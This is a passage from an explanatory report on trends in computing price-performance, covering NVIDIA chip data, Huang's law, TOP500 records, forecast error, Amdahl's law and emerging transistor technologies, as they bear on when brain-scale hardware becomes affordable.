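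Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA datacentre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, 32-bit every 1.67 years, and 64-bit every 2 to 4 years, depending on how much of the chip NVIDIA gave to 64-bit arithmetic. Memory capacity doubled only every 3.3 years and memory bandwidth every 3.4 years. Launch prices doubled every 5 years.

The 16-bit figure includes a large one-off gain. Chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speeds. NVIDIA added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and units for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. The fitted trend rises by nearly four powers of ten over the whole period. Without the tenfold gain from the new circuits, the decade time would be about 6.5 years instead of 4.8.

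Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a 25-fold improvement in chips every five years, or tenfold every 3.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that versions of this claim, known as "Huang's law", compare 16-bit performance on older chips with 4-bit performance on newer ones. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, but engineers cannot keep halving it. Epoch AI's bit-operations measure avoids this inflation because a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

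Rising prices cancel part of the gain in performance. If 16-bit performance grows 62.3% a year and prices grow 14.8%, performance per dollar should grow by 1.623 / 1.148 − 1, or about 41% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' direct fit gives 40.8%, a tenfold increase every 6.7 years. They used current dollars, so their estimate should be compared with Epoch AI's 45%. The two estimates are close, considering how much the methods and periods differ.

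Memory per dollar has improved much more slowly. Capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and memory speed per dollar 7.8%, rates at which a tenfold improvement takes 27 and 31 years. Both figures use the price of the whole chip, including its processors, so they understate progress in memory itself. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found that ordinary computer memory bought separately improved tenfold per dollar every 4.8 years.

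Still, a brain simulation needs its memory close to the processors. If the only way to speed it up were to buy more of these chips for their memory speed, a tenfold improvement per dollar would take five times as long as Epoch AI's rate for arithmetic suggests. A program that mostly multiplies matrices would benefit much more from the trend in arithmetic.

### Whether Moore's law is slowing

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, so the figures for speed and price don't test it directly. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plotted transistor counts for general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025, averaged across the chips released each year, against a line that doubles every two years. The counts have fallen below the line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

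The data come from a processor database that Koomey and colleagues at MIT planned to release in November 2026. According to MIT's project page, the database is meant to cover all kinds of chips, including general-purpose processors, graphics chips and more specialised designs. Comparing the chips' transistor counts with their performance would show how much of the growth in performance still depends on adding transistors.

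Koomey's result is compatible with rapid growth in the performance of AI chips. A chip can do more arithmetic with the same number of transistors if its designers use numbers with fewer bits or devote more of its area to multiplying matrices. A bigger chip can also hold more transistors. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) studied data on more than 4,000 processors and found that graphics chips had kept improving partly because they became larger and ran at higher clock frequencies. They concluded that shrinking transistors remained critical but that design was becoming more important.

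These other gains came with higher power use and launch prices. The power rating of NVIDIA's fastest chips rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Slower growth in transistor counts affects the forecast only if it eventually lengthens D. It had not visibly done so for AI chips by the end of 2025, but some of the gains that made up for it, such as the move to number formats with fewer bits, are hard to repeat.

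### The supercomputer record

The TOP500 list uses the Linpack test to rank the fastest supercomputers whose owners submit results. It has appeared twice a year since 1993, which makes it one of the most consistent records in computing. Between 1993 and 2008, performance on the list grew tenfold every 3.7 years, faster than any price-performance trend fitted to a whole record. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a likely reason was that the number of processors in each machine was also growing exponentially.

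That growth has slowed sharply. To enter the TOP500 list, a machine needed 1.022 petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in June 2019 (CDRinfo, *TOP500 Becomes a Petaflop Club for Supercomputers*, 2019) and 2.857 petaflop/s in November 2026 (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026). At that rate, a tenfold rise takes almost 17 years. The threshold was 2.31 petaflop/s in November 2024 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2024), and at the rate since then, a tenfold rise takes nearly 22 years.

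The combined performance of all 500 machines has grown faster. It was 11.72 exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s) in November 2024, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025), and 19.57 exaflop/s two years later, a rate of tenfold growth about every nine years. But a single machine can change this total considerably. The total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and almost 60% of the increase came from LineShine, a new entry in first place.

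Part of the slowdown probably reflects where buyers now spend their money. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new machines on the November list, the fewest ever, and the ten fastest were the same as in June. The list's organisers say more new hardware is going into AI clusters, most of which never appear on the list. The list also leaves out prices, so its slowdown is weak evidence that computing has stopped getting cheaper. Its rapid growth before 2008 was also weak evidence about price, because some of that growth came from building bigger machines.

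Even for one machine, measured performance varies greatly with the test. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack and 7.92 exaflop/s on a related test that allows lower-precision numbers, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). On a third test, which depends heavily on memory and communication, it reaches only 0.022 exaflop/s. If performance on these tests grows at different rates, as arithmetic and memory have on NVIDIA's chips, each test will also give a different decade time.

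### The rates in one unit

The table converts the main rates to decade times. Moore's law and Huang's law are included for comparison.

| Source of the rate | Period | What grows | Published rate or change | Decade time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | From about 1940 | Operations per dollar | Tenfold in 5.6 years | 5.6 |
| Kurzweil | Twentieth century | Calculations per dollar | Tenfold in 6.7 years | 6.7 |
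| Sandberg and Bostrom | To 2007 | MIPS per dollar | Tenfold in 5.6 years | 5.6 (3.5 to 8.7 by period) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | To 2007 | Linpack FLOP/s per dollar | Tenfold in 7.7 years | 7.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | To 2007 | Memory capacity per dollar | Tenfold in 4.8 years | 4.8 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1993–2008 | TOP500 performance | Tenfold in 3.7 years | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, 470 graphics chips | Doubling in 2.46 years | 8.2 |
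| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar, AI chips sold | 49% a year (36% to 66%) | 5.8 (4.5 to 7.5) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit performance per chip | Doubling in 1.43 years | 4.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit performance per dollar | 40.8% a year | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Memory capacity per chip | Doubling in 3.29 years | 10.9 |
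| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Memory speed per chip | Doubling in 3.41 years | 11.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Memory speed per dollar | 7.8% a year | 31 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Launch price | Doubling in 5.03 years | 16.7 |
| TOP500 | 2019–2026 | Performance needed to enter the list | 1.022 to 2.857 petaflop/s | 16.6 |
| TOP500 | 2024–2026 | Combined performance | 11.72 to 19.57 exaflop/s | 9.0 |
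| Moore's law | From 1975 | Transistors per chip | Doubling in 2 years | 6.6 |
| Huang's law | Recent NVIDIA chips | Performance per chip | 25-fold in 5 years | 3.6 |

For arithmetic per dollar, the estimates based on the most data range from about 5.5 to 8.5 years. The table's faster rates for arithmetic are for whole supercomputers or single chips, where higher spending can explain part of the growth.

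### How error grows with the horizon

A line that fits past data well can still be misleading about the future. Ordinary regression treats each departure from the line as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on later years. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond used a model in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would have been. They tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from the early part of each record and comparing them with later costs.

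In the simplest version of the model, the typical squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The other is there because the forecaster has to estimate the average growth rate from a limited record, and any mistake in it adds to the error every year. Farmer and Lafond found that real shocks tend to be correlated from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

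Suppose that K is 0.1 powers of ten, so that growth in a typical year misses its average by about 26%. With 20 years of data, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error of 0.25 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.8. At 20 years ahead, the typical error is 0.63 powers of ten, or a factor of 4.3, which would move a forecast date by almost four years if D is 5.8. With only three years of data, as in Epoch AI's recent series, the typical error at 20 years ahead is a factor of 17, which would move the date by about seven years for the same D.

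In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave a formula for the performance of the last-place machine on the TOP500 list, starting from about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s and growing tenfold every 3.92 years. Extended from June 2008 to November 2026, the formula predicts about 450 petaflop/s, roughly 160 times the actual figure of 2.857 petaflop/s.

Random shocks are unlikely to explain a miss that large. With K at 0.1 and 15 years of data, the model's typical error over this period is 0.64 powers of ten, but the forecast was off by 2.2. The record had also been very regular until 2008, so there was little reason to assume larger shocks. A better explanation is that the average rate changed, which the simple model does not allow for.

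Their formula for ordinary computers instead underestimated performance per dollar. It implies about 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025, while the AI chips sold then averaged about 8.8 × 10^10 at 16-bit precision, nearly 40 times as much. The comparison favors the newer chips, since Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and the formula was meant for whole computers. But the gap also reflects buyers' shift to a kind of machine that was barely represented in the original data.

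### Exponentials and S-curves

Forecasters who expect growth to level off can fit an S-shaped curve instead. The most common one is the logistic curve,

Y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t0 is the year when Y reaches half the ceiling. Well below the ceiling, this is almost identical to an exponential. Its growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − Y/L), so at 1% of the ceiling growth has slowed by only 1%, and at 10% of the ceiling by 10%.

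The lower end of Epoch AI's interval, 36% a year, corresponds to a slope β about 23% smaller than the central estimate of 49%, so noisy data can easily hide a slowdown of that size. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by 23% when the technology reaches 23% of its ceiling. The technology can then improve only another 4.3-fold, and an exponential forecast at 49% a year would pass the ceiling in less than four years.

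An exponential curve and a logistic curve can fit the same record about equally well and give very different forecasts. The exponential eventually reaches any brain requirement, while the logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, L, and never reaches a requirement higher than the buyer's budget could cover at that ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to early data does not determine the ceiling, because many values of L fit almost equally well until growth has clearly slowed.

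If Kurzweil is right that new technologies keep replacing old ones, computing could keep improving after any one technology reaches its limit. Sandberg and Bostrom thought growth was more likely to end for economic reasons, such as weaker demand, more expensive factories or software efficient enough that customers no longer need faster machines. In a price record, any of these could look the same as a physical limit.

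## Growth in deployed machines without faster single processors

Price-performance kept rising after clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. Epoch AI measured a 37-fold rise in performance per dollar from NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025 (about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price). Most of that rise must have come from scaling routes other than faster clocks, some of which engineers can use only a few times.

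### Where the gains came from

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, broke down a longer period of progress by cause. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, compared the company's K20X chip of 2012 with its B200 of 2024. In those 12 years, the peak speed of one chip running a trained neural network rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
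|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Larger total chip area | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4,800. The breakdown doesn't list clock speed separately, so any increase must be part of the threefold gain from manufacturing. An earlier version, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), stopped at the previous chip, the H100, with a total gain of 1,000. The B200 added another factor of five, with a factor of four from halving the length of the numbers and doubling the chip area, and only about 1.2 from better manufacturing.

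This split probably understates how much smaller transistors contributed. Extra arithmetic units need space on the chip, and shrinking the transistors provided much of it. That fits Sun and colleagues' conclusion that shrinking remained critical.

### More arithmetic per instruction

A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy to select and schedule instructions. A GPU reduces this overhead by grouping many simple cores and having each group run the same instruction on different data. This suits any task that repeats one calculation many times, such as colouring pixels or updating simulated neurons.

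Matrix units spend a smaller share of their energy on overhead because they do more arithmetic per instruction. Dally estimates, for an older manufacturing process, that fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to about 21% of the total. NVIDIA's first matrix units, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four tables of numbers and added a third. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a unit did the 64 multiply-and-add steps for this in one clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one step per cycle.

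Engineers can't repeat a saving of this size, because removing the remaining 21% would make the arithmetic only about 1.3 times as efficient. The gain is also limited to programs that multiply matrices, and spiking brain simulations do little of that.

Skipping zeros has similar limits. NVIDIA chips released since 2020 can double their rated speed if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. A program whose data don't fit this pattern gets no benefit.

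### Shorter numbers

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times. Each halving usually doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory each number occupies. Dally's factor of 32 is larger than the factor of 8 that three doublings would give, partly because multiplier circuits shrink faster than the numbers do. In long multiplication, numbers with half as many digits need only a quarter as many single-digit products.

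Precision can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. If each halving raises speed by a factor of 2 to 3.2 (the average per halving in Dally's breakdown), the two together will raise it by a factor of 4 to 10. At the decade time of 5.8 years used in the opening example, that is about three and a half to six years of growth.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so chips store a shared scale factor with each small group of numbers. This raises storage to 4.5 bits per number in NVIDIA's format, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a paper from Huawei. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the first use of NVIDIA's format to train a language model with billions of parameters on several trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The model was about as accurate as one trained with 8-bit numbers,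 and the hardware does 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic.

That result depended on keeping part of the network at higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. When they kept the last 15% of layers at 16 bits, the models' final prediction errors were within 1.2% and 0.81%, respectively, of those of models trained entirely at 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Short tests can miss such failures, and the ranking of the methods they compared did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

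Keeping 15% of layers at 16 bits cuts the overall speed-up from 4 to about 2.8, if every layer involves equal work and 4-bit layers run four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Better number formats can recover some of the loss. Training in Huawei's own 4-bit format came within 1.55% of the reference error without any of the usual stabilising steps, which often run at higher precision and take extra time.

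Studies of whether to use fewer than four bits per number reach different answers depending on which resource is limited. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best precision for training rises with the computing budget, so the largest projects would move back towards using more bits per number. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that a fixed amount of memory for a model's weights is better used by storing more weights with fewer bits each.

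Brain simulations are often limited by memory. Most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at five bits or less, so very short weights may be enough. But the program also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so shortening the weights saves little memory unless the program can also compress or regenerate the wiring.

### What Huang's law counts

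The faster growth rates quoted for AI chips often include gains from switching to numbers with fewer bits. One such rate is known as "Huang's law", a name that *IEEE Spectrum* coined, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law*. In a version that Jensen Huang presented in 2024, performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with half of the multiplications skipped.

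Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this implies growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest rate they found for any fixed precision. They call mixing precisions questionable for describing the past and "certainly incorrect" for predicting the future. Removing a factor of four for the shorter numbers and two for the skipped zeros leaves a gain of about 130-fold. A program that tolerates 4-bit numbers gets the full speed, but anyone who extends the 1,000-fold trend assumes that NVIDIA can keep shortening numbers indefinitely.

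Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and GB300 mostly avoids this problem because it counts bit-operations. The newest generation is a partial exception because its GPU, the B300, is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, rather than the usual twice as fast. On Epoch AI's scale, the B300 is 184 times as fast as the P100 when measured at 4 bits, close to the published 200, but only 118 times as fast at 8 bits.

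At 5.5 times the price, a 118-fold gain in performance means about 21 times as much performance per dollar, or a tenfold rise every 6.8 years instead of every 5.7. The date in the opening example may be up to a year too early for the same reason, because the example converts Epoch AI's figure to 16-bit arithmetic as if halving the number of bits always doubled speed.

### Larger chips, stacked memory and faster links

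The machines that print circuits with light can expose only a limited area at once. NVIDIA's largest chips had nearly reached that limit, so the B200 joins two maximum-size dies (separate pieces of silicon). The link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for programs to treat the pair as one chip.

Combining two dies of maximum size makes the product faster without necessarily making computing cheaper, because it uses twice as much silicon. Dividing a design into smaller dies can lower costs, since a small die is less likely to contain a manufacturing defect, but dies of maximum size don't have this advantage. NVIDIA allows for defects by including spare cores. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the full design behind the H100 has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the products based on it use either 16,896 or 14,592. Engineers can add a third or fourth die, but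 each one increases the price and power use.

Stacked memory reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data. Memory chips sit in stacks close to the processor and connect to it through thousands of wires. NVIDIA adopted it in 2016 with the P100, whose memory delivered 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the best figure for the previous generation. The B200's memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes per second. Stacked memory is expensive, though, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its advantage nearly disappears when they divide memory speed by the price of the chip.

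Arithmetic has grown much faster than memory speed. The P100 could do about 26 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it read from memory, and the B200 can do about 310. A program that does fewer operations per byte than the chip can leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. Multiplying two large matrices suits these chips because they use each number many times. With matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, a chip performs about 2,700 operations for every number in the inputs and output.

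Delivering spikes in a brain simulation is close to the opposite case, with about one addition for each synapse a spike reaches. Suppose a simulated brain has 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike a second and taking 8 bytes of memory. The additions would use about 4% of one B200's 16-bit capacity. Reading the synapses would take the full memory bandwidth of 100 chips, and storing them would take the memory of about 4,200. The buyer would be paying almost entirely for memory, so growth in FLOP/s per dollar is a poor guide to when this task will become affordable.

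Links between chips have improved too, but those over longer distances are slower. Each B200 can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with other chips in a rack of 72, less than a quarter of the rate at which it reads its own memory. For a brain simulation, delivering huge numbers of tiny messages on time may be a bigger problem than the total volume of data. Paul Christiano's estimate for all the brain's local signals, 10^11 bytes per second, is about 6% of what one of these chips can send and receive. Feng and colleagues gained so much speed by bundling messages because this left fewer to deliver separately.

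### Amdahl's law

Adding processors helps only with work that they can share. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the remaining work, which has to run one step after another, soon dominates. If a fraction p of a task can run in parallel and the machine has N processors, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 99.9% of the work is parallel and the machine has 10,000 processors, the serial part still takes 0.001 of the time the whole job would take on one processor, and the parallel part takes about 0.0001. The total is about 0.0011, so the machine is about 909 times as fast as one processor, less than a tenth of the 10,000-fold speed-up that fully parallel work would allow. Ten times as many processors would raise the speed-up only to about 990, and no number could raise it above 1,000. A speed-up of 9,000 from 10,000 processors requires the serial part to be no more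 than about one part in 90,000 of the work.

The same reasoning applies to the 4-bit training described above, where the 15% of layers left at 16 bits held back the rest.

Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people usually use a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem. If the parallel work grows with the machine while the serial part stays the same, a machine with 10,000 processors that spends 0.1% of its time on the serial part does about 9,990 times as much work as one processor could in the same time.

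Brain simulations can benefit from more processors even if each one is no faster. Each neuron's next state depends on its own current state and on spikes that have already been sent, so processors can update all the neurons at once. A larger network adds more parallel work, while the serial part, mainly synchronizing the processors, grows much less. Real brains are also slow compared with electronics. In a real-time simulation, a processor running at a billion clock cycles per second has a million cycles for each simulated millisecond, which leaves time for some serial work.

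Gustafson's argument no longer applies once the machine holds a model of a whole brain, because the number of neurons stops growing. Extra processors can then only make a fixed task faster. Feng and colleagues saw an early sign of this when their half-size network gained less from extra processors than the full-size one did.

### Power

Each new generation of chips has done more work per joule, but power use per chip has still risen. In Dally's comparison, performance rose 5,000-fold and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so the B200 needs about four times as much power as the chip from 2012. A standard expansion card can receive only about 300 watts, so more powerful chips need special power supplies and cabling. The B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, as much as 55 brains use. Ten thousand of these chips would need 11 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the machine.

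Heat also limits how long a chip can sustain its advertised speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that NVIDIA calculates peak performance at a temporary "boost" clock rate, which would soon push the chip past its power rating and force it to slow down.

Power has not yet become the main obstacle to cheaper computing. The 16-bit performance per watt of NVIDIA's best chip each year doubled every 1.57 years, faster than performance per dollar. But a buyer who expands a cluster faster than efficiency improves will need more electricity every year, and finding a site with enough power can delay the machine even if the buyer can afford the chips.

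### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

The largest machines have grown far faster than price-performance because their owners have spent more. Dally estimates that the computing used to train leading AI models rose about ten-million-fold in the 12 years when chips became 5,000 times as fast. The remaining factor of at least 2,000 came from using more chips and running them for longer. This factor was probably higher, since the 5,000-fold figure includes gains from 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros, which training made little use of at the time. In a June 2026 lecture, summarised in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally also said that companies had met the demand by combining thousands of GPUs.

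Epoch AI's sales figures separate the effects of spending and performance per dollar more directly. Quarterly spending on the AI chips it tracks rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The total computing performance sold per quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, and spending accounted for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

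In the forecast formula, a company that multiplies its budget by ten gets brain-scale hardware one decade time sooner, even if its purchase doesn't lower chip prices. But someone waiting for a $1,000 machine gains nothing directly from that purchase. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of the largest clusters to desktop computers is assuming that desktop buyers' budgets will grow too.

Large purchases can still affect prices indirectly. They fund the development of better chips, as gamers' purchases once did, but strong demand also lets sellers charge more. Google's TPU v6e offered about 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, based on what Google pays to have it made. That is more than twice the average for all AI chips sold at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes part of the difference to NVIDIA's high profit margins. Competition could lower prices by reducing those margins,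 but this would be a one-time gain. Raising the whole average to the TPU's level would equal about 2.4 years of growth.

### Faster software

Buyers can also get more from the machines they already have. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that software, algorithms and specialised hardware would have to replace miniaturisation as the main source of speed. While chips kept getting faster, programmers could write code that was easy to produce but slow to run. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* describes a program built in 20 layers, each adapting existing code at 80% efficiency. The losses multiply, making the program nearly 100 times slower than it needs to be.

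Leiserson and colleagues used the multiplication of two large matrices to show how much faster rewritten software can run. They began with a simple program in Python, a language designed for convenience. Rewriting it in C, which runs closer to the hardware, made it 47 times as fast, and further tuning for the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the Python version, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*.

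Schardl (2023), a co-author of the paper, breaks a similar experiment into steps for a course. Each step is timed on the same multiplication of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

| Change | Running time in seconds | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Reordered loops, to read memory in sequence | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 385 |
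| Loops spread over several cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into blocks that reuse nearby data | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Several numbers per instruction | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |

The final version still used only about 42% of the processor's peak performance, so better code could make it at most 2.4 times faster. The total speedup was enormous because the first version was so slow. Most programs for large brain simulations already use efficient languages and many processors, so they cannot be sped up by anything like 50,000 times. MIT CSAIL also expects software improvements to be less regular than Moore's law, with large gains at first and then smaller ones that take more work.

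Making a chip cheaper improves the forecast's price-performance figures, but tuning a program does not, because those figures already assume peak speed. Tuning can only bring a real program closer to that speed, which could still matter a great deal for the simulations that run at 1 or 2% of peak. A better algorithm can go further because it lowers the brain requirement itself. For example, updating a synapse only when a spike arrives reduces computation by a factor of about 1,000 at one spike a second, equivalent to more than 17 years of hardware progress at the opening example's rate.

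## Laboratory evidence for replacement technologies

Kurzweil's argument for continued growth requires a new technology to be ready when silicon chips reach their limits. He and other forecasters listed candidates, and enough time has passed to check how those candidates fared.

### The lists of 2005 and 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom named eight possible successors to semiconductor chips in 2008.

| Candidate | How it would compute | Position by 2026 |
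|---|---|---|
| Y-branch switches | Steer electrons down one of two paths without stopping them at a barrier | Laboratory devices only |
| Superconducting logic | Represent bits as tiny units of magnetic flux in circuits without electrical resistance | Small experimental processors |
| Optical computing | Use light instead of electric current | Optical links on sale, experimental chips for matrix multiplication |
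| Quantum-dot automata and spintronics | Represent bits by the positions of electrons or the direction of magnetisation | Magnetic memory on sale, logic still experimental |
| Helical logic | Move electrons along spiral paths with an external field | Still a theoretical design |
| Molecular electronics | Make transistors and diodes from molecules, including carbon nanotubes | Nanotube processors with thousands of transistors |
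| Intramolecular electronics | Switch inside a single molecule | No working computer |
| Rod logic | Slide rigid rods a few atoms wide past each other | No working computer |

Kurzweil's 2005 list of replacement technologies overlaps with this one. He considered nanotubes the most promising and also discussed computing with molecules, spin, light and DNA, as well as quantum computing. Chemists have made DNA strands perform logic by binding to one another, but the reactions usually take minutes or hours.

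None of these candidates has replaced silicon transistors in commercial processors. The most likely successor to today's transistor is a pair of silicon transistors, one stacked on the other. The 2008 list of eight candidates did not include stacked silicon, although Kurzweil had mentioned three-dimensional silicon in 2001. The list also omitted the two-dimensional materials that chipmakers now study as a later replacement for silicon.

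### Transistors stacked vertically

Digital chips build their logic from n-type transistors, which conduct when the voltage on their gate is high, and p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. Current chips place the two types side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less of the chip's surface. Researchers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA and others, expect this to shrink circuits by a factor of 1.5 to 2, according to SemiWiki. They do not expect the full factor of two every time because the vertical wiring also needs space.

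*CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from the Belgian semiconductor research centre imec, describes two ways to build the stack. In the monolithic method, engineers make both transistors in one sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential method, they pattern the two levels separately. Each step is simpler, but they have to flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the levels hard to align. Imec, which works with most of the large chipmakers, expects the monolithic method to reach factories first.

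Researchers have already made stacked transistors about as small as chipmakers need. The usual measure is the gate pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates. TSMC reached 48 nanometres in 2023. In 2026 Intel presented working inverters at 45 nanometres that ran on 0.3 to 1 volt, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits* that Samsung had reached 42 nanometres.

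The circuits built so far have far fewer transistors than commercial chips. According to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), TSMC has built a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters used to test speed, with about 1,000 stacked transistors. A commercial AI chip has tens of billions or more.

Reliability is a large part of the difference. In 2026 imec improved the electrical contacts to the lower transistors, which raised their current fivefold and the share that worked from 45% to 85%. At 85%, if failures are independent, the chance that 100 such transistors all work is about one in 11 million. A processor needs billions of working transistors, so manufacturers have to reduce failures to a tiny fraction of a percent and include spare circuits for the rest.

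In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced a stacked design called nanostack. The company reported nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the 2-nanometre chip it unveiled in 2021. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than the 2021 chip. It lists tests of the bonding between layers, the transistor channels and a working inverter, but no test of a complete processor.

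IBM calls this its 0.7-nanometre generation. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* first describes 0.7 nanometres as a width, but later explains that the number identifies a manufacturing generation and does not correspond to the width of the metal wires. Doubling density in five years is much slower than Moore's law, which would have given more than a fivefold increase.

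In the same article, IBM Research estimates that an AI accelerator made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations a second, six times as many as current ones. Doubling the number of transistors and making each 50% faster would give only a factor of three. The estimate must therefore include some other improvement or a comparison with older chips. IBM Research does not break it down.

IBM thinks production could begin in as little as five years, which would match the delay after its 2021 announcement. According to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026), chips with the type of transistor IBM showed in 2021 were starting to reach the market in 2026, although TSMC, Intel and Samsung had developed their own versions.

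### Stacking whole layers of silicon

Manufacturers already sell chips made by bonding finished layers together, including the stacked memory used with AI processors. They cannot align these layers very precisely, so the vertical connections have to be about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, according to the University of Illinois' *A new way to build chips*. Building each new layer directly on the one below would allow much finer connections, but making good silicon transistors normally takes enough heat to damage the circuits underneath.

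Qing Cao's group at Illinois stacked silicon circuits by preparing very thin sheets of crystalline silicon separately and pressing them onto finished circuits with a roll laminator. Particle.news' *University of Illinois Demonstrates Low-Temperature Monolithic 3D Silicon Stacking* reports that the bonding needed no more than 200°C. The group built three layers of 625 transistors each, and 98 to 100% of them worked. The transistors carried about as much current as those in ordinary silicon, and three to four times as much as those from earlier low-temperature methods. *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the circuits took up as little as a third of the area of a flat version.

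Cao said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* that the method is easier and cheaper than previous ways of stacking silicon. That may be true, but a demonstration with fewer than 2,000 transistors cannot show what a large chip would cost. It also does not show that three layers would be cheaper than the same circuits on three times the area of ordinary silicon.

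### A better transistor and a cheaper computer

The forecast depends on computing per dollar, and a denser chip improves that only if its price rises more slowly than its performance. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

transistors per dollar = transistors per wafer × share that end up in working chips ÷ cost of a finished wafer

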